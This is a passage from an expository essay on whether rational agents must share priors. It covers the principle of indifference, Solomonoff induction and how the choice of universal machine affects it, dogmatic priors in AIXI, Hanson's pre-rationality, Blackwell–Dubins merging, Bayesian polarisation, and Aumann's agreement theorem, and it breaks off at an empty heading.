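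Meacham answers that White never explains what it takes to have no more reason for one proposition than for another, and that White's argument works on only some accounts of this. Even if White is right, an agent can't apply the principle until it knows which possibilities are on a par. Meacham also thinks the problem arises everywhere. Someone who knows only that today is Monday or Tuesday seems required to give each day a credence of 1/2, but spreading credence evenly over the inverse of the time since the universe began would slightly favour Monday. You might object that this is an unnatural way to measure time, but Meacham replies that one description of the world could be more natural than the rest without giving anyone a reason to spread credence evenly over it.

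The principle of *maximum entropy*, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes championed, extends indifference to agents who know something. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly they are spread, and under the principle an agent should adopt the most even spread that fits what it knows. If an agent knows only that the rolls of a die average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, it should give a one a probability of about 0.05 and a six about 0.35, with the other numbers in between. If it knows nothing about the die, it should give each number 1/6. The difficulty about description remains, because an agent has to choose a list of possibilities before it can calculate an entropy. For the cubes, it still has to choose between length, area and volume.

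Williamson posits one initial probability function that measures roughly how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. The probability of a hypothesis on a person's evidence is its probability under this function, conditional on everything the person knows. Williamson offers no way of calculating the function, and thinks philosophers can use the idea without defining it, much as mathematicians use the idea of a set. If he is right, there is a single prior that could make Uniqueness true. But two agents who disagree about the function's values can't use it to find out which of them is mistaken.

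### Shorter programs, higher priors

Ray Solomonoff published the most precise proposal in 1964. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, presents it as an ideal answer to the question of what our priors should be. It is a method for predicting sequences of 0s and 1s, and it applies broadly because such a sequence could encode everything a person has ever seen and heard.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a *universal* Turing machine can run any program that any other Turing machine can run. Choose a universal machine U and feed it random bits, as if you were tossing a fair coin for each one. A given program of *n* bits comes up with a chance of 2^(−n), so short programs come up more often than long ones. The *universal prior* of a string x is the chance that U's output begins with x:

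> M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and the sum runs over every program p that makes U print output beginning with x. To avoid double counting, it leaves out programs that only add bits to a shorter program already included. After seeing x, an agent with this prior conditionalises and has credence M(x1)/M(x) that the next digit is 1.

Suppose an agent has seen 0101010101. Suppose also that, on U, the shortest program that alternates 0 and 1 forever is 20 bits long, and the shortest program that alternates for ten digits and then prints only 1s is 30 bits long. Both programs fit the data, but the first has 2^10 (1,024) times the weight of the second. If we count only these two, the agent is nearly certain that the next digit is 0.

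The most important property of the universal prior is *dominance*. Let q be any computable rule for assigning probabilities to sequences, and let K(q) be the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate q. Then for every string x,

> M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(q)) × q(x).

The inequality holds because some of the random inputs to U begin with the program for q, and these alone contribute the amount on the right. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, uses it to limit how much worse the universal prior can do than q. Suppose a predictor loses one bit for giving probability 1/2 to the digit that came up, two bits for giving it 1/4, and so on. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the universal prior loses at most K(q) bits more than q does. If q has a 100-bit program, it can beat the universal prior by at most 100 bits, even over a million digits.

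Many people think this vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is sceptical. The guarantee comes from dominance, which requires only that every computable rule has some positive weight, and mathematicians can define the same class of priors without referring to program length. He also points out that the prior contains an assumption about the world, namely that some computable process generates the data.

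Under this assumption, the hypotheses of an ideal agent that uses the universal prior might not include a world containing another agent like itself. Sterkenburg shows that no program can calculate the universal prior's predictions, so an agent that made them would be doing something no program could do.

### What the choice of machine changes

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own universal prior. Since any of them can run an interpreter for any other, there is a limit to how far they can differ. By the *invariance theorem*, for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

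> |K(h) − K′(h)| ≤ c,

where K and K′ are the lengths of the shortest programs for h on the two machines. The constant is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters, and it is the same for every h.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weight of a hypothesis. The weight of h is 2^(−K(h)), so changing the length of its shortest program by c bits changes its weight by a factor of 2^c. This factor can be as large as 1,024 if c is 10, and about 10^30 if c is 100, which is about the number of bits in a dozen characters of text. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a looser limit of 4^c for weights scaled to sum to 1, because the scaling can itself differ by a factor of up to 2^c.

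A second machine, V, shows how this can happen. If V's input begins with 00000, it prints ten alternating digits and then only 1s. If the input begins with 11111, V runs the rest of the input on U. V is universal because it can run anything that U can. On V, the program that alternates forever needs 25 bits, and the one that switches to 1s after ten digits needs only 5. An agent that uses V therefore gives the second hypothesis about a million times the weight of the first. The agents that use U and V have seen the same ten digits and calculated correctly, but each is nearly certain of a different eleventh digit.

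For some purposes, the choice of machine makes little difference. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the theorems in this field hold for every universal machine, and it attributes to its own theory only the predictions that don't depend on the machine. The choice also matters little to a forecaster with a very long stream of data from a computable source, because the predictions of any two universal priors almost certainly converge on such data.

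The choice of machine matters when there is little data compared with c, or when an agent has to act before more arrives. It also matters for hypotheses that make the same predictions. For example, one hypothesis might say the universe stops just beyond the furthest point anyone could ever observe, and another that it goes on. No observation will change the ratio of their probabilities, so the choice of machine fixes it permanently. Arbital's dialogue uses a more ordinary example, the prior probability that Canada is planning to invade the United States. The theory assigns this a number only after someone has picked a machine.

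Several researchers have looked for a way to pick a universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight the machines by how easily they can simulate one another, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. Young considers averaging over all the universal machines, which replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights, and proves that this yields exactly the same class of priors as before.

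*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on one machine as a *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on because they expect others to do so. This would give them a common prior, but only by convention, and someone who used a different machine would not be irrational. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory offers a better argument. All universal priors have the guarantees that make them attractive, so a case for one machine over the others must rest on something else. He thinks such a case would look very much like a case for a particular bias about what the world is like.

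### A universal prior that prevents exploration

The choice of machine can harm an agent that acts more than one that only predicts, because an acting agent sees only the results of what it does, while a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. It has a universal prior over computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to rewards in the distant future.

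Leike and Hutter show that a badly chosen universal prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy at all, as long as it expects the policy to bring in some small amount of reward. They call this a *dogmatic prior* and construct it as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior over environments, ξ, and choose a policy.
2. Define an environment, ν, that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.
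3. Combine them as ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, where ε is a small positive number. The combination still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior too.

As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays at 1 to ε. If values range from 0 to 1, departing from the policy is worth 0 if ν is correct and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent will stay with a policy that it expects to be worth only 0.05, even if another policy would earn nearly 1. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly, but its prior keeps it to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

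AIXI has made no error in calculation, and it still learns to predict the results of its own policy. It is wrong only about what would happen if it departed from that policy, and because it never does, it never finds out. An agent with the same history but a more ordinary prior would expect a departure to be harmless and might try one.

One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and acts for a while as if it were true. But the dogmatic agent has no reason of its own to explore, since it expects exploring to be disastrous. Exploration can also be a bad idea. Leike and Hutter note that one well-studied exploring agent has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

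Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind a dogmatic prior is unnatural, but finding a rule that excludes it is harder. By their calculations, when ε is 0.01, an interpreter for the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one needs at most 7 bits. An interpreter in the other direction needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. If the policy is as simple as "do nothing", both interpreters are short, so a rule requiring only short interpreters would not exclude the dogmatic machine.

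### Where priors come from

An agent can also examine the prior it already has. Suppose you learned that you believe fleas sing because an experimenter altered your brain to give you odd beliefs. It would seem irrational to go on believing it. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) starts from cases like this and argues that agents who think about the origins of their priors can't easily keep priors that differ from each other's.

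He imagines an earlier version of each agent that doesn't yet know which priors nature will hand out. This earlier self has a *pre-prior*, which covers both ordinary events and the assignment of priors to agents. Hanson then imposes a condition that he calls *pre-rationality*. For any event E and any assignment of priors,

> pre-prior credence in E, given the assignment = the agent's own prior credence in E under that assignment.

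In other words, an agent's prior should be what its earlier self would have arrived at on learning which priors everyone had received.

Suppose Ana's prior that the coin is biased is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.1. Suppose also that Ana thinks she could just as easily have received 0.1 and Ben 0.5, whether or not the coin is biased. Then her earlier self would learn nothing about the coin from finding out who received which prior, so her earlier self's credence that the coin is biased should be the same in both cases. But pre-rationality requires that credence to be 0.5 in the actual case and 0.1 in the swapped case. To keep her prior, Ana has to believe that she would have been more inclined to suspect a bias only in situations where a bias was more likely. She must also believe that, given her own prior, Ben's carries no information about the coin.

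Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If their priors differ because one inherited a gene for a certain outlook, neither can think their own prior is a better guide, because which genes people inherit has nothing to do with the size of the universe. He concludes that if agents have similar enough views about how they got their priors, those priors can't differ.

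The proof is short and valid, so the question is whether to accept pre-rationality. Coherence and conditionalising don't imply it. If Ana's prior treats facts about her genes as irrelevant to the coin, she can learn all about them, conditionalise correctly and stay at 0.5. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum essay, describes the condition as requiring an agent to treat the details of its own creation like an update, and says that Hanson's argument is not clearly right but deserves careful thought. One reason for doubt is that no agent ever had an earlier self that could make this update. The pre-prior is also just another prior, and it needs justification as much as the first one did. The singing fleas example doesn't show that we need pre-priors either. Most people already think that beliefs produced by tampering with brains are usually false, so they can give up the belief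 by ordinary conditionalising.

Even with pre-rationality, two agents can keep different priors if each believes that its own prior tracks the truth better than the other's. This is the dispute about origins in Hanson's title. He thinks such a belief conflicts with what scientists know about inheritance, and for human beings he is probably right. But this is a fact about how people get their priors, and it needn't be true of every possible reasoner. The argument also fails for an agent that is certain it could not have had any other prior, because that agent gives the case where the priors are swapped a probability of 0.

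Twelve years later, Hanson overstated his result when he titled a blog post about the argument *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. A common prior also need not be a good one. Hanson allows that a prior may depend on attitudes that a whole species shares, so a species whose members were all equally overoptimistic might pass his test.

### What greater intelligence adds

As two agents with different priors become more intelligent, they will think of more hypotheses. A person who sees 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29 may find no pattern, while a better reasoner notices that each number from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two and expects 47. The agents will also get better at working out how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. Many human disagreements probably arise from failures at these two tasks, and greater intelligence would remove them.

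It is much less clear that more computing power would change the agents' initial weights on hypotheses. Ana and Ben already agree that three heads multiply the odds of a bias by about 4.1, and more computing power would only add decimal places. Arbital's dialogue compares Solomonoff's theory to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Perfect play can be computed because the rules of chess determine which positions are wins, but the rules of probability don't determine Ana's and Ben's prior odds.

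The probability of the evidence given a hypothesis can also depend on priors. If "the coin is biased" means only that its chance of heads is not exactly 1/2, the probability of three heads is an average over the possible biases, and two agents can calculate it correctly but get different answers. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over every chance from 0 to 1 gets 1/4, while one that expects a chance close to 0.8 gets about 0.51.

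Leike and Hutter's results suggest that it would be circular to define the correct prior as the one that the most intelligent possible agent would have. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by the reward it would earn across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior, but can score close to 0 if the measure uses a different universal prior. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", is almost the most intelligent one possible under some universal prior. Other measures of intelligence may avoid universal priors, but any average over possible environments needs weights. We could instead compare agents' actual records, but agents with equally good records can still have priors that disagree about the future.

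Those who believe in objective norms for priors can reply that this picture of intelligence leaves out reflection. People already accept norms that don't follow from coherence. If all you know about an event is that it has a 50 per cent chance of happening, your credence in it should be 0.5. If every emerald anyone has seen is green, you should expect the next one to be green, and not expect emeralds first seen after some future date to be blue. Philosophers arrived at these norms by thinking hard about examples. A much better thinker might discover enough others to rule out all but one prior.

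This reply succeeds only if there are enough norms to single out one prior and reflection leads every sufficiently intelligent agent to them. The norms philosophers have found so far don't single one out. Meacham thinks some norm connecting credences with chances is probably correct, but says that it leaves a broad range of priors permissible, and that adding the other familiar norms doesn't rule out moderate permissivism. Only strong versions of the principle of indifference would rule it out, and that principle seemed obvious until people reflected on cases like the cube factory.

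It is also doubtful that reflection would lead every agent to the same prior. Reflection has to start from judgements about which conclusions are reasonable. The agent that became less confident of seeing a black raven after seeing a hundred black ones might find nothing wrong with that, and keep its prior however long it reflected. Defenders of objective norms can reply that this agent isn't reflecting ideally. But if reflection counts as ideal only when it reaches the right norms, the claim that ideal reflection would find them is trivial.

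There may still be objective norms for priors. Similarly, nobody could persuade an agent that rejected the basic rules of logic to accept them without relying on logic, yet few people conclude that logic is a matter of taste. But philosophers already include obedience to logic in the definition of an ideal agent. They would have to add the norms for priors too, because an agent could be coherent and capable of unlimited calculation without following them.

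## Whether more evidence brings different priors together

After three heads, Ana's credence that the coin is biased was 0.80 and Ben's was 0.31. Suppose they keep watching and 40 of the first 50 tosses land heads. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of these tosses if the coin is biased divided by their probability if it is fair:

> (0.8/0.5)^40 × (0.2/0.5)^10 ≈ 15,000

Ana's odds that the coin is biased go from 1:1 to about 15,000:1, and Ben's go from 1:9 to about 1,700:1. Her credence is now 0.9999 and his is 0.9994. The gap between their credences grew from 0.40 before any tosses to 0.49 after three, then shrank to almost nothing. Ana's odds are still nine times Ben's and always will be, but this makes little difference to how they would bet now.

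Many Bayesians have used this pattern to answer the complaint that their theory makes science subjective. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that it was one reason people call empirical research objective. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that Bayesians have claimed too much for the pattern.

### The merging theorem

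David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result in 1962. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

"Not too opinionated" stands for a condition called *absolute continuity*. Ana's credences are absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's if Ben gives positive credence to every proposition to which Ana does. Suppose that both see the same growing stream of data, and that the stream would eventually settle every proposition they care about. Let d be the largest difference between their credences in any one proposition, including propositions about the whole infinite future. If Ana's credences are absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, she gives probability 1 to d shrinking to 0. If his are also absolutely continuous with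 respect to hers, so does he.

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* follows the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far. For Ana and Ben, this ratio is 1 before the first toss, about 1.9 after three heads and about 5 after the 50 tosses. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Ben always expects the ratio after the next toss to equal the ratio now. Before the first toss, he gives heads a probability of 0.53 and Ana gives it 0.65. He therefore expects 0.53 × (0.65/0.53) + 0.47 × (0.35/0.47), which is 1.
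2. A quantity that behaves this way and can't fall below 0 settles down to a limit with probability 1. Here the limit is 5 if the coin is biased and 5/9 if it is fair.
3. Because of absolute continuity, Ana also gives probability 1 to the ratio settling down, and to the limit being greater than 0.
4. If the agents still disagreed much about future tosses, those tosses would be likely to move the ratio. Once it has settled, they must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

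*Convergence to the truth* is a different property, and it concerns a single agent. According to a theorem that goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949, if a Bayesian agent's data would eventually settle a hypothesis, the agent gives probability 1 to the claim that its credence in the hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version in 1982 for hypotheses stated in a formal language.

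Two agents can come to agree on something false. If the coin's actual chance of heads is 0.6, a possibility neither Ana nor Ben has considered, both will become almost certain that it is fair, because a fair coin fits the tosses better than one with a chance of 0.8.

Whether an agent really would find the truth depends on its prior and on the problem. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results by the statistician David Freedman. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, as a coin toss or die roll does, the data will almost certainly lead an agent to the true chances as long as its prior gives some credence to every range of values around them, however narrow. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, most priors fail for most hypotheses, in a technical sense of "most".

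### How long merging takes

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the agents will agree. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic who at first gives heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist who gives it 8/9, watching a coin whose chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differed by only about 0.01, but their credences in some proposition about the coin still differed by 0.23. In another 80 simulations, the coin's chance of heads was drawn from the sceptic's prior. In about a third of these, their credences in some proposition about the coin still differed by at least 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. Agreement was slowest for coins that hardly ever landed heads, because the optimist's prior gave such coins almost no credence.

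Agreement can take arbitrarily long. If Ben's prior that the coin is biased were one in a trillion, he would typically need about 140 tosses of a biased coin to reach even odds. With a prior of 10^(−1000), he would need about 12,000. However many times he tosses a biased coin, some prior above 0 would leave him confident that it is fair. A single observation can also be expected to push two agents further apart, even when the next one is certain to bring them together.

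### What the agents rule out

Suppose Carla is certain that a coin's chance of heads is below 1/2 and spreads her credence evenly over the values from 0 to 1/2. Dev spreads his evenly from 0 to 1. Carla's credences are absolutely continuous with respect to Dev's, so she is certain that their credences will merge. Dev gives merging a probability of only 1/2. If the chance of heads is really 0.7, he will come to think it is about 0.7, while Carla will treat the extra heads as luck and settle just below 1/2. Then d will approach 1, the largest possible difference.

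Nielsen and Stewart prove that this pattern is general. Dev's credences are a mixture of two parts, one absolutely continuous with respect to Carla's and one concentrated on something she has ruled out. If the first part has weight δ, Dev must give probability δ to merging with Carla and 1 − δ to d approaching 1, which leaves no probability for their ending up moderately far apart. The result assumes that Carla doesn't rule out any finite run of data that Dev thinks possible, so the two can differ in this way even if no finite experiment could produce a result that either of them had ruled out.

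Defenders of merging might reply that rational agents shouldn't give any possibility credence 0. This is easy with a finite list of hypotheses, and most people would call it sensible, but it is impossible when there are too many possibilities. An agent who thinks a coin is fair must give credence 0 to each particular infinite sequence of heads and tails, though one of them will occur if the tossing never stops. Every agent must therefore give credence 0 to some possibilities in such cases, and coherence doesn't require two agents to choose the same ones.

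Nielsen and Stewart also point out that absolute continuity is a poor measure of how close two opinions are. Credences of 0.01 and 0.99 in a proposition are compatible with it, but credences of 0 and 0.000001 may not be. They conclude that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. Their argument matters less where agents consider the same countable list of hypotheses and give each some weight. For example, any two universal priors satisfy a form of the condition, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight the other gives it.

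### Evidence that drives agents apart

In a 1979 experiment, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same mixed set of studies, and each side became more confident in its view. Nielsen and Stewart show that two coherent agents who conditionalise on the same evidence can also become more confident in opposing views, though psychologists had taken the experiment's result as a clear failure of reasoning.

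In one of their examples, two experts forecast an election between two parties, each of which has two candidates in its primary. The first expert thinks candidate 1 is the weakest of the four, and the second thinks she is the strongest. Both learn that candidate 1 has won her party's primary and that candidate 3 has won the other party's. The first expert's credence that candidate 1's party will win the election falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and the second's rises from 7/12 to 2/3.

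Shared evidence can also make agents disagree about a proposition they had agreed on. Suppose that one agent has credence 0.1 in a proposition G and the other has 0.9, and that both think a coin is fair and has nothing to do with G. Let M be the proposition that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Both give M a credence of 0.5. If they learn that the coin landed heads, their credences in M become 0.1 and 0.9, because M is then true exactly when G is. If they learn that it landed tails, their credences become 0.9 and 0.1.

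Evidence polarises two agents about a hypothesis when it makes the less confident one less confident and the more confident one more confident. This happens exactly when the less confident agent thinks the evidence is less likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the more confident agent thinks it is more likely. Ana and Ben can't polarise over whether the coin is biased, because they agree on how likely each result is under each hypothesis, so their confidence always moves in the same direction.

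These examples show that polarisation doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, though the people in the 1979 experiment may still have been. They are also consistent with the merging theorem, because further data can undo the polarisation. The two agents who disagree about M will agree again once they find out whether G is true.

### Uncertainty about how to read the evidence

Ana and Ben know that a biased coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, but in most real disputes people are also unsure how the evidence relates to the question. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show that even a very small amount of this uncertainty can leave a large disagreement that never ends.

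In their main example, two economists read the same endless series of studies to find out whether a policy works. Each study reports success or failure. The first economist starts with credence 1/3 that the policy works and the second with 2/3. The first is almost sure that studies are right 70 per cent of the time, and the second is almost sure that the figure is 72 per cent. Each puts 99.9 per cent of their credence on a band one percentage point wide around their own figure. They keep the other 0.1 per cent for the possibility that the studies are uninformative, in which case all rates of reported success are equally likely, whether or not the policy works.

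Suppose that in the long run 70 per cent of the studies report success. The first economist expected this figure if the policy works, so her credence rises above 0.9999. The second economist expected 72 per cent if the policy works and 28 per cent if it doesn't. Since 70 per cent fits neither, he concludes that the studies are uninformative and his credence returns to 2/3. If the figure had been 72 per cent, he would have become almost certain that the policy works, and her credence would have returned to 1/3. Before reading any studies, each economist is nearly certain of learning the truth and that the other won't learn it.

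Absolute continuity holds here, and the economists' forecasts merge, with both coming to expect about 70 per cent of future studies to report success. They still disagree about the policy, which is what they wanted to know about. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement on that question because the studies don't settle it.

More reports of success can make someone less confident that a policy works. Acemoglu and colleagues give a good example of how this can happen. Finding radioactive residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

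Whether disagreement lasts depends on the form of the agents' uncertainty as well as its size. In any model where agents know what the signals mean, adding certain kinds of uncertainty about their meaning produces lasting disagreement, even if the amount is arbitrarily small. In one standard case, disagreement lasts if the agents' credences fall off slowly for frequencies further from the one they expect, but disappears if they fall off as fast as a normal distribution does. Agents with very little uncertainty may agree closely for a long time before their opinions separate.

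### Whether Bayesians must expect to succeed

The theorems on merging and convergence describe what agents expect to happen. As the philosopher Clark Glymour noted in 1980, they show that a rational Bayesian is certain of reaching the truth, not that the Bayesian will reach it. Belot argues that this certainty is a fault, and that a theory that requires it forces a kind of arrogance on agents.

One of Belot's cases concerns an agent who sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number, meaning that the digits eventually repeat the same pattern forever. Suppose the agent is open-minded, so that whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would raise its credence in "rational" above 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. Someone choosing the digits could then make it change its mind forever. Belot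 shows that such an agent never settles on an answer for "typical" sequences, meaning all except a set that topologists consider negligibly small. But the agent gives probability 0 to seeing a sequence on which it never settles.

Several replies question whether "typical" in this sense should worry anyone. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that the topological standard is self-defeating, because an agent who followed it would need extreme prior credences about, for example, whether the frequency of 1s ever settles down. They suggest instead that people with rival opinions are modest if they let new facts resolve their disputes. *Pride and Probability* adds that convergence to the truth is typical, even by the topological standard, for several natural classes of problem, though not for all complex ones.

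Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that most of the worry disappears if we take the theorems to describe learning from a very large but finite number of observations. An agent can then expect to get close to the truth while allowing for some chance of failure at every stage. Brian Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against agents with precise credences but holds that it doesn't extend neatly to agents with imprecise ones, and counts this in favour of imprecision.

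Adam Elga replies by dropping a premise of the theorems called *countable additivity*. It requires an agent's credence that one of an infinite list of incompatible propositions is true to equal the sum of its credences in each of them. Suppose that an agent has credence 0.5 that all ravens are black. For each number *n*, it also has some credence that the *n*th raven it sees will be the first that isn't black, but these credences add up to only 0.25, even though its credence that there will be an exception somewhere is 0.5. As it sees more and more black ravens and no exceptions, its credence that all ravens are black approaches 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, but never exceeds it. The agent can work this out in advance, so it isn't certain that it will converge to the truth.

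This shows that coherence without countable additivity allows humility. But because of that humility, no amount of evidence will convince this agent that all ravens are black, even if they are. Gong et al. argue that the supposedly modest credences that Elga proposed, and similar ones from Nielsen and Stewart, can do worse and converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

### Judging priors by where they lead

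Traditional Bayesians try to derive convergence from norms for priors, and countable additivity is one of the norms they need. Lin instead treats convergence as a basic requirement and asks which priors satisfy it.

Lin illustrates this with a scientist who asks whether all ravens are black and assumes that any exception would turn up eventually. His norm requires the scientist's credence in the true answer to approach 1 in every possible case that fits this assumption, which is stronger than requiring it with probability 1. Together with conditionalising, the norm rules out a prior of 0 for "all ravens are black". The two also require the scientist's credences in "all black" and in each possible place for the first exception to add up to 1, which rules out the prior in the last example. Lin therefore derives this instance of countable additivity without assuming it.

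The norm has more striking consequences when a scientist has to fit a curve to noisy data without assuming that the curve is a straight line or any other particular shape. Lin draws on a 1998 theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, who considered a series of increasingly complex models, the *k*th of which divides the range into 2^k equal steps. If a prior is countably additive, gives some credence to every region within each model, and leads to the true curve whatever it is, then the credence it gives the *k*th model must eventually fall faster than 1/2^k, and even faster than 1/k!. Coherence alone doesn't require this form of Occam's razor, and Lin argues that the advice to spread credence evenly conflicts with it.

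If two agents satisfy Lin's norm on the same question, their credences in the answer must approach each other in every possible case, because both approach the truth. Neither has to assume anything about what the other rules out. But the norm permits any prior credence strictly between 0 and 1 that all ravens are black, and it constrains only what credences approach in the long run. An agent whose confidence that the next raven is black falls after seeing a hundred black ones can still satisfy it, as long as the agent's credences eventually approach the truth. Lin's proposal therefore narrows the range of acceptable priors but doesn't give two agents a reason to agree after any particular amount of evidence.

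### Questions that data cannot settle

Lin's norm also assumes that any exception would eventually be observed. If a white raven could stay hidden forever, an endless run of black ones would be compatible with both answers, and no agent could be sure of reaching the truth in both cases.

If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything an agent could observe, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds between them never change. Belot gives the example of trying to learn from tosses alone whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Agents will learn from the tosses whether it favours heads, but those who start with different opinions about its value will keep them. Someone could settle the coin's value by looking at it, but no experiment could decide, for example, between versions of quantum mechanics that predict the same results for every experiment.

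More evidence can also fail to produce agreement about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Acemoglu and colleagues mention games in which players never make certain moves and so never learn how the others would have responded. Two players can watch the same game forever and still disagree about those responses. Similarly, an agent with a dogmatic prior never tries the actions it expects to be disastrous, so it never learns what they would have led to.

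## Agreement from knowing each other's credences

Opinions can merge when agents with different priors see the same data. Agreement can also arise when agents share a prior but see different data. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two ideal reasoners have the same prior, and their posteriors for some proposition are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if their evidence is very different. Once their posteriors are common knowledge, they can't keep different credences and attribute the difference to their evidence, even if they have shared only their credences.

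### What each agent can tell

Aumann's model begins with a set of *states*, each a complete description of one way things could be, including what each agent learns. An *event* is a set of states, and it happens when the actual state is one of them. Each agent has an *information partition*, which divides the states into cells that don't overlap. The agent learns only which cell contains the actual state. It *knows* an event if every state in that cell belongs to the event, and its credence in a proposition is the prior probability of the proposition given that cell.

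Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and a proposition H is true only in states 3 and 4. Ana and Ben have these partitions:

> Ana: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}
>
> Ben: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

The actual state is 1. Ana learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3. H is true in one of these, so her credence in H is 1/3. Ben learns that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his credence is 1/2.

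Ana and Ben know each other's credences before either speaks. Every state that Ana considers possible lies in Ben's first cell, so she knows that his credence is 1/2. Ben can't tell whether Ana's cell is {1, 2, 3} or, if the state is 4, {4, 5, 6}. But her credence would be 1/3 in both cases, so he knows it too. They therefore disagree even though they have the same prior and know each other's credences. Aumann gives an example with four states in which this also happens.

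The theorem doesn't apply because Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his credence. For all Ben knows, the state is 4. If it were, Ana would think it might be 5 or 6, where Ben's credence would be 0, so she wouldn't know his credence.

### Common knowledge and the proof

Common knowledge requires every further layer of this kind, without end. If two people witness an accident and see each other there, the accident becomes common knowledge between them. Aumann's model has an equivalent test that avoids checking infinitely many conditions. An event is *evident* if, whenever it happens, every agent knows that it has happened. In terms of partitions, this means that no agent has a cell that lies partly inside the event and partly outside it. Something is common knowledge in a given state if it holds throughout some evident event that contains that state.

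We find the smallest evident event around a state by starting with Ana's cell, adding every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, then every cell of Ana's that overlaps the result, and continuing until nothing changes. Each round corresponds to one more "knows that". In the example, Ana's cell {1, 2, 3} overlaps Ben's {1, 2, 3, 4}, which overlaps Ana's {4, 5, 6}, which overlaps Ben's {5, 6, 7, 8}, and so on until all nine states are included. Ben's credence is not 1/2 in every one of these states, so his credence is not common knowledge.

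The proof of the theorem is short:

1. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's credence in H is *a* and Ben's is *b*. Let E be the smallest evident event that contains the actual state. Then Ana's credence is *a* and Ben's is *b* in every state in E.
2. No cell of Ana's crosses the boundary of E, so E is made up of whole cells of hers.
3. The prior probability of H given any one of these cells is *a*. The prior probability of H given E is a weighted average of these values, so it is also *a*.
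4. E is also made up of whole cells of Ben's, so by the same reasoning the prior probability of H given E is *b*. Therefore *a* = *b*.

Wei Dai explains the third step in a forum essay, *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*. If you knew only E and that any further information Ana might have would bring your credence to *a*, then your credence would already be *a*. In *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Leifer and Duarte (2022) trace the result to the way common knowledge is built out of whole cells and the rule for conditioning on new information. They show that the result therefore still holds when agents describe their uncertainty with quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities.

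Ana and Ben must each know what the other would learn in every state, though not what the other has actually seen. Aumann thinks this is not a substantive assumption, because the description of a state already includes what each person learns in it. The assumption that evidence forms a partition is more substantive. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has constructed cases in which agents with a common prior agree to disagree once assumptions of this kind are weakened.

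### Reaching agreement by talking

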